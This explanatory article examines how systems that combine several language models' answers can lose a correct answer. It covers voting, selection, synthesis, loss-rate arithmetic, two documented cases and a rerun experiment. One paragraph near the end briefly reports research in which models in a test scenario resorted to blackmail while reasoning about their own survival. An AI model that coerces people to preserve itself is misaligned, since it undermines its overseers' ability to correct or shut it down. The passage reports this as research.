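# Why combining several language models' answers can lose a correct answer that one of them gave

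## How several models' answers are combined, and what it means to lose a correct one

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Two models often answer the same question differently, and so do two runs of one model, because each run chooses its words partly at random. Many systems now put one question to several models and have a further model turn the replies into a single answer. The hope is that the models will make different mistakes, so that the combined answer is right more often than any one model's. This often works, but sometimes the system loses a correct answer, meaning that one of the models answered correctly and the combined answer is wrong.

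Suppose a mathematics problem has the correct answer 15. Three proposers, which may be different models or separate runs of one model, answer it without seeing each other's replies. Each writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, and then gives a number. Two give 12 and one gives 15. An aggregator, which may be a fourth model or one of the three again, then reads the problem, the traces and the numbers and writes the final answer. If it writes 12, the correct answer that one proposer gave has been lost.

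Companies already sell this arrangement. In February 2026 the AI search company Perplexity introduced Model Council, which runs a question on three models at once and has a separate model review the results, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026). Microsoft's Researcher tool has a mode with the same name. Microsoft says this mode keeps each model's full report available and adds a summary on top showing where the models agree and where they diverge. Its users can therefore still find a dissenting answer, which they couldn't do if they received only a merged reply.

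### The Mixture-of-Agents design

Most later work starts from Mixture-of-Agents, a design that Wang, Wang and colleagues first made public in June 2024 and set out in full in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2025). It arranges models in layers. In the default version, six open models of that time, among them Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, Llama-3-70B-Instruct and WizardLM-2-8x22B, first answer the user's question independently. In the next layer, each of the six receives the question and all six answers, and writes a new answer. A model in this middle layer is both an aggregator, because it combines the previous layer's answers, and a proposer, because it passes its own answer to the next layer. In the last layer, a single model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, reads the six revised answers and writes the reply to the user. A cheaper variant, MoA-Lite, has only two layers. The design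 needs no training because it uses only ordinary prompts.

The aggregator's prompt contains an instruction, a numbered list of the responses, and the user's original query. The instruction is to "synthesize these responses into a single, high-quality response" and to evaluate them critically, since some of the information may be biased or incorrect. The reply "should not simply replicate the given answers" but should be refined, accurate and comprehensive. This makes sense for a request such as "how do I become an author?", where six partial replies can be combined into a better one. It fits a problem with one right answer less well, because if a proposer has correctly answered 15, the aggregator can do no better than copy that answer.

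*The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) words the task differently. It tells the aggregator that possibly "any, all, or none of these solutions are correct or complete" and has it use them as starting points, correcting mistakes and filling gaps. This wording allows that a single proposal may be right as it stands, though it too asks for a new solution at the end.

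Wang and colleagues expected gains because a model tends to write a better response when it can see other models' responses, even if those models are weaker than itself. They call this the collaborativeness of language models. In their first experiment, they gave six models each other's answers, and all six scored higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. This benchmark has 805 instructions, and a GPT-4-based evaluator estimates how likely each reply is to win against GPT-4's own, with a correction for length. Their full design scored 65.1% using only open models, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then the top model on the leaderboard.

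Those scores measure preference, and merging answers works well for that. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to talk about the song "Smooth". One proposal described the musical style, another identified the singer and the guitarist, and a third mentioned the song's twelve weeks at the top of the American charts. The aggregated reply included all of these details. Wang and colleagues also tried a ranker, in which the aggregator model only picks the best of the six responses. It did clearly worse than having the aggregator write a new response, so they infer that the aggregator does more than choose among the responses it receives.

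Results on problems with definite answers are more mixed than the headline result. On MATH, a set of competition problems, dbrx-instruct got 31.4% right alone and 45.6% when it aggregated the six models' answers. Mixtral-8x22B went from 28.2% to 53.4%. These gains are large, but WizardLM, one of the six proposers, scored 54.4% by itself. If WizardLM did as well as a proposer as it did alone, then with dbrx-instruct as aggregator, WizardLM must have been right and the final answer wrong on at least 8.8% of the problems (54.4 minus 45.6). Stronger aggregators did beat every proposer. Llama-3-70B, for example, reached 58.4% in the second layer. But even that score doesn't measure how many correct proposals were lost.

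All of these models are long out of date, but the basic arrangement of proposers and an aggregator is still used. Later work has questioned parts of the original account. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025), for example, disputes that mixing different models helps more than sampling one good model repeatedly.

### Voting, selection, synthesis and routing

An aggregator that writes freely is only one way of getting from several models to one answer. The alternatives differ most usefully in what they are able to return. For the three proposals above, 12, 12 and 15, the possibilities look like this:

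| Method | What it works from | What it can return | Can it be right when every proposer is wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | The final answers only | 12 | No |
| Selection | The answers, usually with their reasoning traces | 12 or 15 | No |
| Synthesis | The answers, usually with their reasoning traces | 12, 15 or something new | Yes |
| Routing | The question, as a rule before any answer exists | Whatever the one chosen model answers | No |

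Majority voting counts answers and ignores the reasoning, so it can never return 15 here, however good the argument for 15 may be. Selection can return 15, because the aggregator reads the traces and may find the error behind the two 12s. Synthesis allows the widest range of answers. It can repair a flawed set of proposals, but it can also produce a 13 that no model proposed. In practice, a synthesiser often returns one of the proposals. Zhao and colleagues train their aggregator to do both, adopting a correct candidate where there is one and building a new solution where there isn't. The distinction between selection and synthesis therefore describes what a system is allowed to do, and a system that allows synthesis may still have only selected an answer on a given question.

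Routing picks one model for each question and returns its answer instead of combining several. This leaves no other answers to lose, but the router can pick the wrong model. How well routing works depends on whether the question can be used to predict which model will get it right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used GPT-5-mini as the router over fifteen models, with a short description of each one's strengths, and it sent every query to the model that was best overall. Routing helped more on hard MATH problems in Hu (2026), *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, where a simple trained router raised the score from 46.8% for the default model to 58.8%. A perfect router would have scored 60.0%.

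Some systems fall between routing and the other methods. In *Beyond Gemini-3-Pro*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a system that collects several models' responses, uses similar past questions to estimate how reliable each model is on the current one, and discards the weak responses. If only one response remains, it becomes the final answer; if several do, an aggregator combines them. They argue for switching between the two because routing is stable but can't do better than the model it picks, whereas aggregation can, but it exposes the aggregator to bad input.

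Voting, selection and routing each return an answer that some model in the pool gave, so none of them can be right on a question that every model got wrong. Chen writes the resulting ceiling on accuracy as 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. The idea is older than language models, and Chen traces it to earlier research on combining classifiers. A hypothetical selector that picks a correct answer whenever a model gave one would reach this ceiling, and the literature usually calls it an oracle. Synthesis is the only method in the table that can exceed the ceiling.

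### Available answers, losses and the gain identity

A correct answer is *available* on a question if at least one proposer gave it. A *loss* is a wrong final answer on such a question, and the *loss rate* is the share of questions with an available correct answer that end in a loss. Losses are often described in other terms. *Pass@K* is the share of questions on which at least one of K runs succeeds, and *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes its failure cases as those where Pass@K succeeds and the aggregator fails.

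Losses alone don't show whether combining was worthwhile. That requires comparing the final answer with a *reference answer*, which can be the majority answer, the first sample, or the best single proposer's answer. If the reference comes from the pool, every question falls into one of three groups: the reference is right, the reference is wrong but another proposer is right (Hu calls these questions *recoverable*), or no proposer is right.

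The *recovery rate* is how often the final answer is right on the recoverable questions. The *retention rate* is how often it is right where the reference was already right, and one minus the retention rate is the *harm rate*. Every recovery adds a correct answer to the reference's score and every harm removes one, which gives an identity for any method that returns one of the proposed answers:

**gain over the reference = (share of recoverable questions × recovery rate) − (share of reference-correct questions × harm rate)**

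This is a matter of counting, so it holds for any models. Hu adds a condition for cases where the selector gives no usable choice, because its output is unreadable or the tests it relies on don't run. The system then falls back on the reference. The version above counts each fallback by its result, as either a missed recovery or a retained answer.

Suppose several proposers answer 100 questions, and an aggregator always returns one of the proposed answers. At least one proposer is right on 84 questions, and the best proposer is right on 72. The 12 questions that the best proposer missed but another proposer got right are recoverable. No proposer solved the remaining 16.

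| Invented ledger | Questions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best proposer right | 72 | 66 | 6 |
| Best proposer wrong, another proposer right | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| No proposer right | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Total | 100 | 71 | 29 |

The aggregator recovers 5 of the 12 correct answers that the best proposer missed (a recovery rate of 42%) and spoils 6 of the 72 that the best proposer got right (a harm rate of 8%). Its score of 71 is only one point below the best proposer's, but it loses 13 of the 84 available correct answers, a loss rate of about 15%. Those 13 are the 6 it spoiled and the 7 it failed to recover.

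Even a small harm rate can make the aggregator less accurate than the best proposer alone. The best proposer is right on six times as many questions as are recoverable, so each percentage point of harm cancels six points of recovery. At a harm rate of 8.3%, the aggregator would have to recover half of the recoverable questions just to match the best proposer's accuracy.

Real pools can have similar proportions. Hu took five answers per problem from one open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, and had a model of the same family select among them. The first of the five served as the reference. Over 2,888 observations (the tasks, each run with up to three random seeds), the first answer was right 2,089 times. In another 339 cases it was wrong but one of the other four was right, again a ratio of about six to one. The selector chose a correct answer in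 199 of those 339 cases and replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 98 of the 2,089. This gave 101 more correct answers, a gain of 3.5 percentage points, and the identity gives the same figure: 11.7% × 58.7% minus 72.3% × 4.7%. Despite the gain, selection lost 238 available correct answers, the 98 it replaced and 140 it failed to recover. Loss rates elsewhere depend a good deal on the benchmark and the pool.

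How good an aggregator looks depends on the reference it is compared with, even when its answers stay the same. If a majority vote in the invented example were right on 66 questions, the same aggregator would be five points ahead of it, with the same 13 losses. In Tang and colleagues' results, Mixture-of-Agents averaged 67.6 across nine benchmarks, using the three models that had done best on each benchmark's training questions. It beat a majority vote among three models chosen the same way (64.6) and the strongest single model overall, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (65.6), but scored below a reference that takes the best open model separately for each benchmark (70.6). That reference uses hindsight, because it picks each winner by its test results. The best proposer in the ledger is also picked with hindsight, and a user facing a new question doesn't know which proposer that will be.

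A synthesiser may be right on questions where every proposer was wrong, so its gain includes a third term in addition to the two above. This term is the share of questions with no available answer multiplied by how often the final answer is right on them. Suppose the invented aggregator solves 3 of the 16 questions that every proposer got wrong. Its score rises to 74, two points above the best proposer, but it has still lost 13 available answers. A synthesiser's overall accuracy can therefore hide its losses. A method that must return one of the proposed answers cannot offset its losses this way, so they equal the number of available answers minus its score.

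The size of this third term varies. *Compute as Teacher* (2025), in which a model synthesises one answer from several of its own attempts, reports a correct synthesis on only about 1% of questions with every attempt wrong. Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, studied such questions directly, using a small model (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) and problems from two mathematics competitions. Given four wrong solutions to combine, the model was right 15.5% of the time.

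When an aggregator answers correctly although every proposed solution is wrong, it may have pieced together good steps from those solutions. Farmanfarmaian points out that it could equally have ignored them and solved the problem afresh, and tested this by giving the same model only the problem. The model was right 27.7% of the time, compared with 15.5% when it saw four wrong solutions, so on average seeing them made it less accurate. Aggregators can sometimes recombine steps from wrong solutions. In an artificial task where the answer was the sum of two numbers, each found in a different wrong solution, the aggregator got 77% right and the model without the solutions got none. But a correct answer to a question that no proposer solved is weak evidence of recombination, and the 15.5% shouldn't be taken as a general rate because it comes from one small model on two sets of thirty problems.

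### Wrong answers that are not losses

Many of a system's errors have nothing to do with aggregation, such as those on questions that no proposer answered correctly. Chen found that all 67 models in a pool ranging from small open models to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH. No selector could have picked a correct answer to those 17, so they don't belong in the denominator of the loss rate. Dividing losses by all questions makes an aggregator look safer than it is.

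Grading errors are harder to spot. A benchmark usually relies on a program to extract the final answer from a model's response, and the program can make mistakes. An early extractor in Chen's study looked for the first letter of a multiple-choice answer and misgraded wordy models. Its accuracy figure for one of them, Llama-4-Maverick, was off by 0.26. Aggregators are especially likely to be misgraded because they tend to quote the proposals before giving their own answer, so a program that takes the first answer it finds may grade a proposer's answer instead.

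Farmanfarmaian tested how much the scoring method mattered by generating new responses and scoring each in two ways. On questions where at least two of the four proposals were correct, one aggregator saw each proposal's working up to its first stated answer, and another saw only the answers. The first seemed to beat the second by 16 points under one scoring method, but by less than one point when responses were scored by the last answer in the text. Hu had to exclude an observation with the opposite defect, in which a selector appeared to find a correct answer where there was none. The selected program passed, although the records marked all five candidates as failures.

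The answer key can also make a reasonable answer count as a loss. Suppose a problem asks how many ways six people can form two teams of three. The answer is 10 if the teams have no names and 20 if they do. If the key has 20, one proposer gives 20, and the aggregator settles on 10, this is counted as a loss, even though the aggregator's reading of the question is at least as natural as the key's. A wrong key is worse, because it turns a wrong proposal into an "available answer" and penalises the aggregator for rejecting it. Rates computed from the key can't reveal these problems, so someone has to read the question. A faulty key could also explain why every model misses a particular problem.

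A correct answer can be lost without being outvoted. In the example of 12, 12 and 15, it was outvoted because it was a *minority answer*, meaning that fewer proposers gave it than gave some rival. But three proposers can also answer 12, 13 and 15. Each answer then has one proposer behind it, so the correct one is not a minority answer. Voting can't settle such a split without an arbitrary rule (Farmanfarmaian's voting baseline breaks ties by the alphabetical order of the answers). An aggregator that reads the reasoning should have its best chance of choosing correctly here, because no majority favors a wrong answer.

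The available evidence suggests that a model choosing among several answers can lose a correct one even when no majority opposes it. Kankariya and Arık (2026), in *PoTRE*, ran Gemini-3-Flash-Preview through four reasoning procedures on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, and had the same model choose among the four results. All four answers differed on 208 of 2,464 questions. One of the four was correct on about 43 of those 208 (20.7%), but the final answer was correct on about 12 (5.8%), so at least 31 correct answers were lost. Picking one of the four at random would have been right roughly 5% of the time. Kankariya and Arık conclude that the aggregator needs some agreement among the proposals as a reference point. That explanation is still a guess, because it rests on 43 questions, all from the hardest end of a hard benchmark.

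## Two documented cases, step by step

Tang and colleagues describe two losses in an appendix. In each, three proposers gave three different answers. The appendix prints the question, the answer key, the proposals and the aggregator's output, so readers can follow how the correct answer was lost. The first question comes from Humanity's Last Exam and the second from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Tang and colleagues took most of the model answers from the stored collection that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLMRouterBench*, and queried the models for any that were missing. Every model had to answer in a single response, without outside tools.

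### Case 1: how many characters fit into 9,351 digits

The puzzle is about two ancient books from a Chinese tomb, the *Ching* and the *Shu*. The *Ching* contains exactly 9,999 symbols, each standing for a decimal digit. Some of them encode a program of 108 instructions for a mechanical computer, and the rest are data that the program decodes into a secret message. The message is written in the characters of the *Shu*, the computer's manual, which uses only 108 different characters. The task is to find "the highest number of characters" that can come out of the *Ching*. The answer in the key is 4598.

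At six digits per instruction, the program takes up 648 digits, which leaves 9,351 for the data. The models then went different ways:

| Role | Model | Digits of data | How it turns digits into characters | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer 1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 9,351 | Largest L for which 108^L is below 10^9351 | 4598 |
| Proposer 2 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 9,351 | Three digits for each character | 3117 |
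| Proposer 3 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 9,350 | Length in base 108 of the largest number that fits | 4599 |
| Aggregator | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 9,351 | Length in base 108 of the largest number that fits | 4599 |

Proposer 2 reasoned that two digits give only 100 codes, too few for 108 characters, so each character needs three digits. This works but wastes space, because three digits give 1,000 codes and only 108 are needed. Proposer 2 also cited the manual's length of around 3,000 characters as support, but that is unrelated to the length of the message.

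The other two proposers treated the data as one enormous number and rewrote it in base 108, with one digit per character, which packs the message much more tightly. Their answers differed by one, and a smaller version of the puzzle shows why. Two decimal digits can hold 100 numbers, from 0 to 99. An alphabet of six characters gives 36 two-character messages, which all fit, and 216 three-character messages, most of which don't. Some three-character messages do fit, because 99 is 243 in base 6. So the answer is 2 if every message of that length has to fit, and 3 if only one has to.

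The same thing happens at full size. There are 108^L possible messages of L characters, and the data can take 10^9351 different values. Every message of length L therefore fits as long as

**108^L ≤ 10^9351, which means L ≤ 9351 / log₁₀(108) ≈ 9351 / 2.03342 ≈ 4598.65**

L must be a whole number, so the longest length at which every message fits is 4,598. This is the key's answer.

To confirm 4599, the aggregator compared two powers of 108 with the largest number the data can hold. It correctly found that 108^4598, about 10^9349.68, is below that number and that 108^4599, about 10^9351.72, is above it. The largest number therefore has 4,599 digits in base 108, just as a number between 100 and 1,000 has three digits in base 10. But this only shows that some messages of 4,599 characters fit. About 19% of them do, since 10^9351 divided by 108^4599 is roughly 0.19. If the characters are numbered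 from 0 to 107, a message of that length can fit only if its first character is numbered 20 or lower.

Tang and colleagues attribute the wrong answer to "incorrect ceiling/range logic" in proposer 3's final "+ 1". That is a little harsh, because rounding the logarithm down and adding one is the standard way to count a number's digits, and proposer 3 applied it properly. The formula gives the greatest length at which some sequence of characters fits, whereas the key requires every sequence of that length to fit. If someone asked for the highest number of people who can fit in a lift, few would insist that every possible group of that size must fit. Since "highest number of characters" can be read either way, "correct" in this case means matching the key.

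Other questions in this benchmark have similar problems. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions with experts and models. They passed 668 unchanged, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain, and the defects they list include ambiguous wording. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), the paper by the benchmark's creators, gives a much lower figure. It estimates that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public set. The creators also accepted an exact-answer question only if every model they tried on it had failed, and a question whose key rests on an unusual reading would easily pass that filter. This doesn't prove that 4598 is a bad key, but it is a reason not to treat the aggregator's 4599 as a simple mistake.

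The aggregator's answer is off by one part in 4,598, and it could plausibly have been graded as correct. A language model judges answers on this benchmark, and its instructions let it accept a numerical answer "within a small margin of error". Tang and colleagues mark the answer as incorrect, which is reasonable for a count.

The aggregator's answer seems to combine two proposals. Its digit count of 9,351 matches proposer 1's (and proposer 2's), and its final "+ 1" matches proposer 3's. Proposer 3 had counted 9,350 digits because the computer uses its last two memory addresses for input and output, and the last symbol of the *Ching* would land on one of them. The aggregator didn't adopt this arguably more careful count. Using 9,350 digits gives 4598.16 and using 9,351 gives 4598.65, but both round down to 4598, so the aggregator's answer differs from the key only because of the "+ 1".

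### Case 2: a performer's date of birth

The second question asks for a young performer's full date of birth, which the answer key gives as a day in early November 2008. Proposer 1, Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507, gave that date in one sentence, with no explanation. Proposer 2, GLM-4.6, gave a date in December 2004, also with no explanation. Proposer 3, the reasoning version of proposer 1's model, declined to give a full date. It wrote that a date in January 2009 is common online but unverified, and that press reports from 2015 and 2016 gave the performer's age as 6 or 7, which strongly suggested 2009.

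The aggregator was again Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507. It answered that the performer was born in 2009, exact date unverified, and rated its confidence as high. The answer omits the day and month, and the year doesn't match the answer key. SimpleQA grades unattempted questions separately, so declining to answer might at least have avoided an incorrect grade.

The age reports don't support 2009 as strongly as the aggregator assumed. A child born in either early November 2008 or January 2009 would be 6 for most of 2015 and 7 for most of 2016. Reports of a 6- or 7-year-old in those years rule out proposer 2's date in 2004, but they fit the correct date as well as they fit 2009. In the aggregator's version, the reports date from late 2015 and give the age as 6. That does favor 2009, because a child born in early November 2008 would have turned 7 by then, but proposer 3's account was less specific. The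 aggregator may have drawn on such reports from its training data, or it may have made proposer 3's account more precise than it was.

The aggregator also wrote that "some sources" give November 2008 or December 2004, and it treated both dates as probably wrong, though one was correct. Proposers 1 and 2 had given these dates, and the aggregator had no way to look up sources, so it was most likely describing the two proposals as if they were conflicting websites. If so, it treated its own correct answer the same as GLM-4.6's wrong one. Neither came with any evidence, while proposer 3's answer at least came with an argument.

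### Did another proposal sway the aggregator?

Tang and colleagues write that proposer 3's confident but flawed reasoning swayed the aggregator in the first case. They attribute the second loss to the combination of proposer 3's caution and proposer 2's conflicting date. They offer both cases as a reason for their system's switch to routing.

Pressure from a majority can't explain either loss, because the proposers gave three different answers in each case. Only one of the three proposers answered 2009, although Tang and colleagues call it a "plausible-sounding consensus".

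Lack of ability doesn't fully explain the losses either, because in both cases the aggregator was the same model that had answered correctly as a proposer. This is the best evidence for the "swayed" account, since the model was right on its own and wrong after reading the other answers. But that compares only one run with another, and a model's answers vary from run to run. The paper on Humanity's Last Exam warns that models sometimes get its questions right inconsistently, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale got only about 27% of the test questions from this benchmark right. The models ran at a temperature of 0.2, which reduces this randomness but doesn't remove it.

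Suppose that the model answers 4598 half the time and 4599 the other half, whatever else it reads. If one run is the proposer and another is the aggregator, the proposer will be right and the aggregator wrong in a quarter of such pairs, even though the other proposals had no influence. In another quarter, the aggregator will be right and the proposer wrong, but nobody would choose those pairs as examples of a misled aggregator. Tang and colleagues tested on roughly 1,950 questions from these two benchmarks and chose one loss from each to illustrate their point. With that many questions, they could expect to find some losses that fit their explanation by chance.

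The error in case 1 could also have come from the correct proposal. Proposer 1 wrote that it would convert the data to base 108, and described its result, 4598, as the number of base-108 digits obtainable. Read literally, that description gives 4599, the number of base-108 digits in the largest number. An aggregator that checked 4598 against the description could have changed it to 4599 without using proposer 3's answer. The aggregator's output is equally consistent with this explanation and the published one.

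Proposer 3's "Confidence: 95%" is weak evidence too. The benchmark's standard prompt requires every model to end with a confidence score, so having one does little to distinguish proposer 3 from the others. The appendix shows no confidence score for proposers 1 and 2, perhaps because it shortens their answers. If they also wrote 95%, the score gave the aggregator no reason to prefer proposer 3.

In the second case, Tang and colleagues fault the aggregator for overriding the most competent model. Their system estimated proposer 1's reliability at 0.84 and that of each other proposer at 0.43. But according to the paper's formula, the aggregator receives the joined responses without these scores, so it had little basis for identifying the most competent model and deferring to it.

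Tang and colleagues also report broader evidence that weak proposals do harm. The system's average score across nine benchmarks rose from 71.09 to 72.15 when it could discard weak responses. This makes the "swayed" account more plausible in general, but it doesn't show what went wrong on these two questions. Finding that out would require rerunning the aggregator without the suspected cause, and the paper reports only one output per case and no such reruns.

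### An experiment that would identify the cause

Researchers who study failures in systems of language models increasingly use reruns of this kind. *DoVer* (2025) presents a debugging method that tests an explanation of a failure by editing the suspected step, replaying the run and checking whether the outcome changes. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues in its title for the same kind of test, in which researchers change something earlier in a run and run the system again before blaming it for the failure.

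One rerun isn't enough, because of the randomness described above. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each multiple-choice question 100 times with a hint toward a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and 100 times without it. They counted a hint as effective if it made the model choose the hinted answer at least ten percentage points more often. A misleading proposal is much like such a hint, so the same design would work for an aggregator.

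For the first case, the experimenter would keep the model, the prompt and the temperature fixed, shuffle the order of the proposals in every run, and record how often the final answer is 4599:

| What the aggregator reads | What the result would reveal |
|---|---|
| The question alone | How often the model answers 4599 without any proposals |
| All three proposals | Whether the published output was typical or a fluke |
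| Proposals 1 and 2 only | Whether proposal 3 made 4599 more likely |
| Proposals 1 and 2, and a different answer from proposer 3's model | Whether proposal 3's argument mattered, or just the presence of a third answer |
| All three, without the confidence line in proposal 3 | Whether the stated 95% mattered |
| All three, with proposal 1 reworded to say that every message must fit | Whether proposal 1's loose wording led to 4599 |

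If the "swayed" account is right, 4599 should be rare in the first and third rows and common in the second. If it is already common when the model sees only the question, the proposals weren't the main cause. With 100 runs per row and rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance, so detecting a subtle effect, such as that of the confidence line, would take several hundred runs.

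Removing one proposal at a time can still mislead. Suppose the model answers 4599 in 20% of runs when it sees only the question, and in 80% when it sees proposal 1, proposal 3 or both. Removing just one of them would not change the rate, so the experimenter might wrongly conclude that neither had an effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), which describes a tool for tracing failures by resampling single steps, handles such interactions with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint effect among its contributors. The experimenter would measure the rate for all eight combinations of the three proposals, including none, and then average the change each proposal makes when it is added, over every possible order of adding them. In this example, proposals 1 and 3 would each get half of the 60-point increase.

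The replacement texts should come from real model runs. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning, the effects were small and unstable. Sentences the model had generated in that context changed its decisions much more. This problem may be milder here because the aggregator reads the proposals rather than writing them, but it could still respond unusually to one that looks artificial.

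Reading the aggregator's explanation more closely would not establish whether proposer 3's answer influenced it. Macar and colleagues also studied models that resorted to blackmail in a test scenario and wrote sentences about their own survival while reasoning. Removing those sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, even though they looked like the motive. In the hint experiment, a hint could change the answer without the reasoning ever mentioning it. So the similarity between the aggregator's "+ 1" and proposer 3's doesn't show that one came from the other, and quite different wording wouldn't rule out an influence.

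The second case needs the same reruns, with the share of fully correct dates as the outcome. The experimenter would remove the refusal and the 2004 date separately, because Tang and colleagues blame both. The experimenter could also add a reason to proposer 1's bare date, to test whether the correct answer was lost because it came without one. Even clear results would cover only two hand-picked questions. To estimate how often persuasive proposals cause losses, the experimenter would need to do the same reruns on a random sample of losses.

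## How often correct answers are lost on different benchmarks

Two hand-picked examples can't show how often correct answers are lost. Measuring that requires recording, for each question, whether any proposer was right and whether the final answer was. Few papers report a loss rate, but three include enough counts to calculate one. Kankariya and Arık give counts for Humanity's Last Exam, and Hu gives them for programming tasks and science questions. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers two sets of factual questions, but its counts have to be reconstructed from rounded percentages and may be off by one or two.

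| Source | Benchmark | Proposers | Aggregator | Correct answer available | Lost | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kankariya and Arık | Humanity's Last Exam | Four procedures on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same model | 1,399 | 151 | 11% |
| | Same, with web search | Four procedures on Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same model | 1,615 | 155 | 10% |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | Four procedures on Gemini 3 Pro | Same model | 1,269 | 169 | 13% |
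| | Humanity's Last Exam | Four procedures on Gemini 3 Flash | Same model | 1,199 | 204 | 17% |
| | Humanity's Last Exam | Four procedures on Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Same model | 592 | 212 | 36% |
| | Humanity's Last Exam (2,158 questions) | Four procedures on DeepSeek V3.2 | Same model | 696 | 265 | 38% |
| Hu | LiveCodeBench | Five samples of Qwen3.6-35B | Same family | 2,428 | 238 | 10% |
| | LiveCodeBench | Five samples of Qwen3.6-35B | Smaller model, other family | 2,428 | 282 | 12% |
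| | GPQA-Diamond | Five samples of Qwen3.6-35B | Same family | 301 | 28 | 9% |
| | GPQA-Diamond | Five samples of Qwen3.6-35B | Smaller model, other family | 301 | 32 | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues | MuSiQue | Three runs of small models | Plain judge | about 1,007 | about 271 | 27% |
| | TriviaQA | Three runs of small models | Plain judge | about 2,083 | about 327 | 16% |

In every row, the aggregator had to pick one of the proposed answers. The rates range from 9% to 38%, but a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean a better aggregator, because the rows also differ in the questions, the number of proposers and how often the proposers disagreed. Hu's rows count each question up to three times, once per random seed. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

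### Four procedures on one model

Kankariya and Arık's system runs one model through four procedures. In the first, one copy of the model proposes an answer and another criticises it for up to five rounds. If the critic never approves, the procedure returns nothing. The second divides the work among a planner, an executor and a verifier. The third generates eight candidates and has a judge pick one, and the fourth reasons step by step. The same model then reads the answers with their rationales and selects one. Every model got all 2,500 questions, except DeepSeek V3.2, which got only the text questions.

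The table slightly understates how often the whole system loses a correct answer, because the third procedure discards seven of its eight candidates before the final selection. If one of those seven was correct and no procedure returned a correct answer, the question counts as having no correct answer available.

Even though it lost some correct answers, the system with Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 1,248 questions correctly, compared with 1,210 for the best single procedure. That gain of 38 questions was about a fifth of the 189 that a perfect selector would have gained. With the other two Gemini models, the system also achieved roughly a fifth of the possible gain.

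Kankariya and Arık looked separately at questions on which a correct answer was outvoted. The selector found the correct answer less than half the time with each of these models: 58 of 140 questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro (41%), 56 of 170 with Gemini 3 Flash (33%), 61 of 206 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet (30%) and 46 of 209 with DeepSeek V3.2 (22%).

The selector also loses correct answers that weren't outvoted. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the selector lost 151 correct answers, 82 of which were outvoted. On the other 69 questions, no wrong answer had more support than the correct one. For the other models in this comparison, between 32% and 44% of losses were on such questions.

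The paper divides the number of recovered minority answers by the total number of questions and reports the result as a "net accuracy gain" of 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points. For example, 58 out of 2,500 is 2.32%, and 46 out of 2,158 is 2.13%. This gain is not net, because the calculation does not subtract the questions on which the majority was right and the selector overturned it.

For Gemini 3 Flash, the other counts put a rough limit on that deduction. Of its 204 losses, 90 were not outvoted answers. On about 31 of those, all four answers differed. That leaves about 59 on which the correct answer either had the most support or tied with a wrong one. If it had the most support every time, these losses would cancel all 56 recoveries. Some of the 59 were probably two-against-two ties, so the true gain over voting is likely somewhere between zero and 2.2 points. (Ties make this inexact, since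 a vote needs some rule to settle them.)

A separate comparison with voting also suggests a small gain for Gemini 3 Flash. A vote among eight independent runs scored 39.1%, and the full system scored 39.8%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the vote scored 46.2% and the full system scored 49.9%. But the vote and the selector worked from different proposals, so some of that gap may come from the four procedures rather than the selection.

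Gemini 3 Flash's results also show how the loss rate changes as the four answers diverge:

| Different answers among the four | Questions | Correct answer available | Final answer right | Loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,217 | 52.6% | 52.4% | under 1% |
| 2 | 718 | 52.6% | 35.9% | 32% |
| 3 | 321 | 38.6% | 23.4% | 39% |
| 4 | 208 | 20.7% | 5.8% | 72% |

A selector can't lose a correct answer when all four answers agree, so the tiny difference in the first row must come from grading or from how the answers were grouped. The loss rate is by far the highest when all four differ, but there are few such questions, and they seldom have a correct answer among the four. About 120 of the roughly 200 losses came from questions with two different answers. The exact boundaries between the groups are uncertain, because another breakdown in the same paper puts 904 questions in the groups with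 three or four different answers, while this one puts 529 there.

### When the proposers nearly always agree

GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions. Hu sampled five answers to each question from Qwen3.6-35B and did this three times, giving 594 pools of five answers. The first answer was correct in 283 pools. Only 18 other pools contained a correct answer. The same-family selector recovered the correct answer in 5 of those 18 but replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one in 15 of the 283, so it produced 10 fewer correct answers than always keeping the first.

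The gain identity shows how little chance it had:

**3.0% × 27.8% − 47.6% × 5.3% ≈ −1.7 percentage points**

With 15 correct answers spoiled, the selector would have had to recover 15 of the 18 just to break even.

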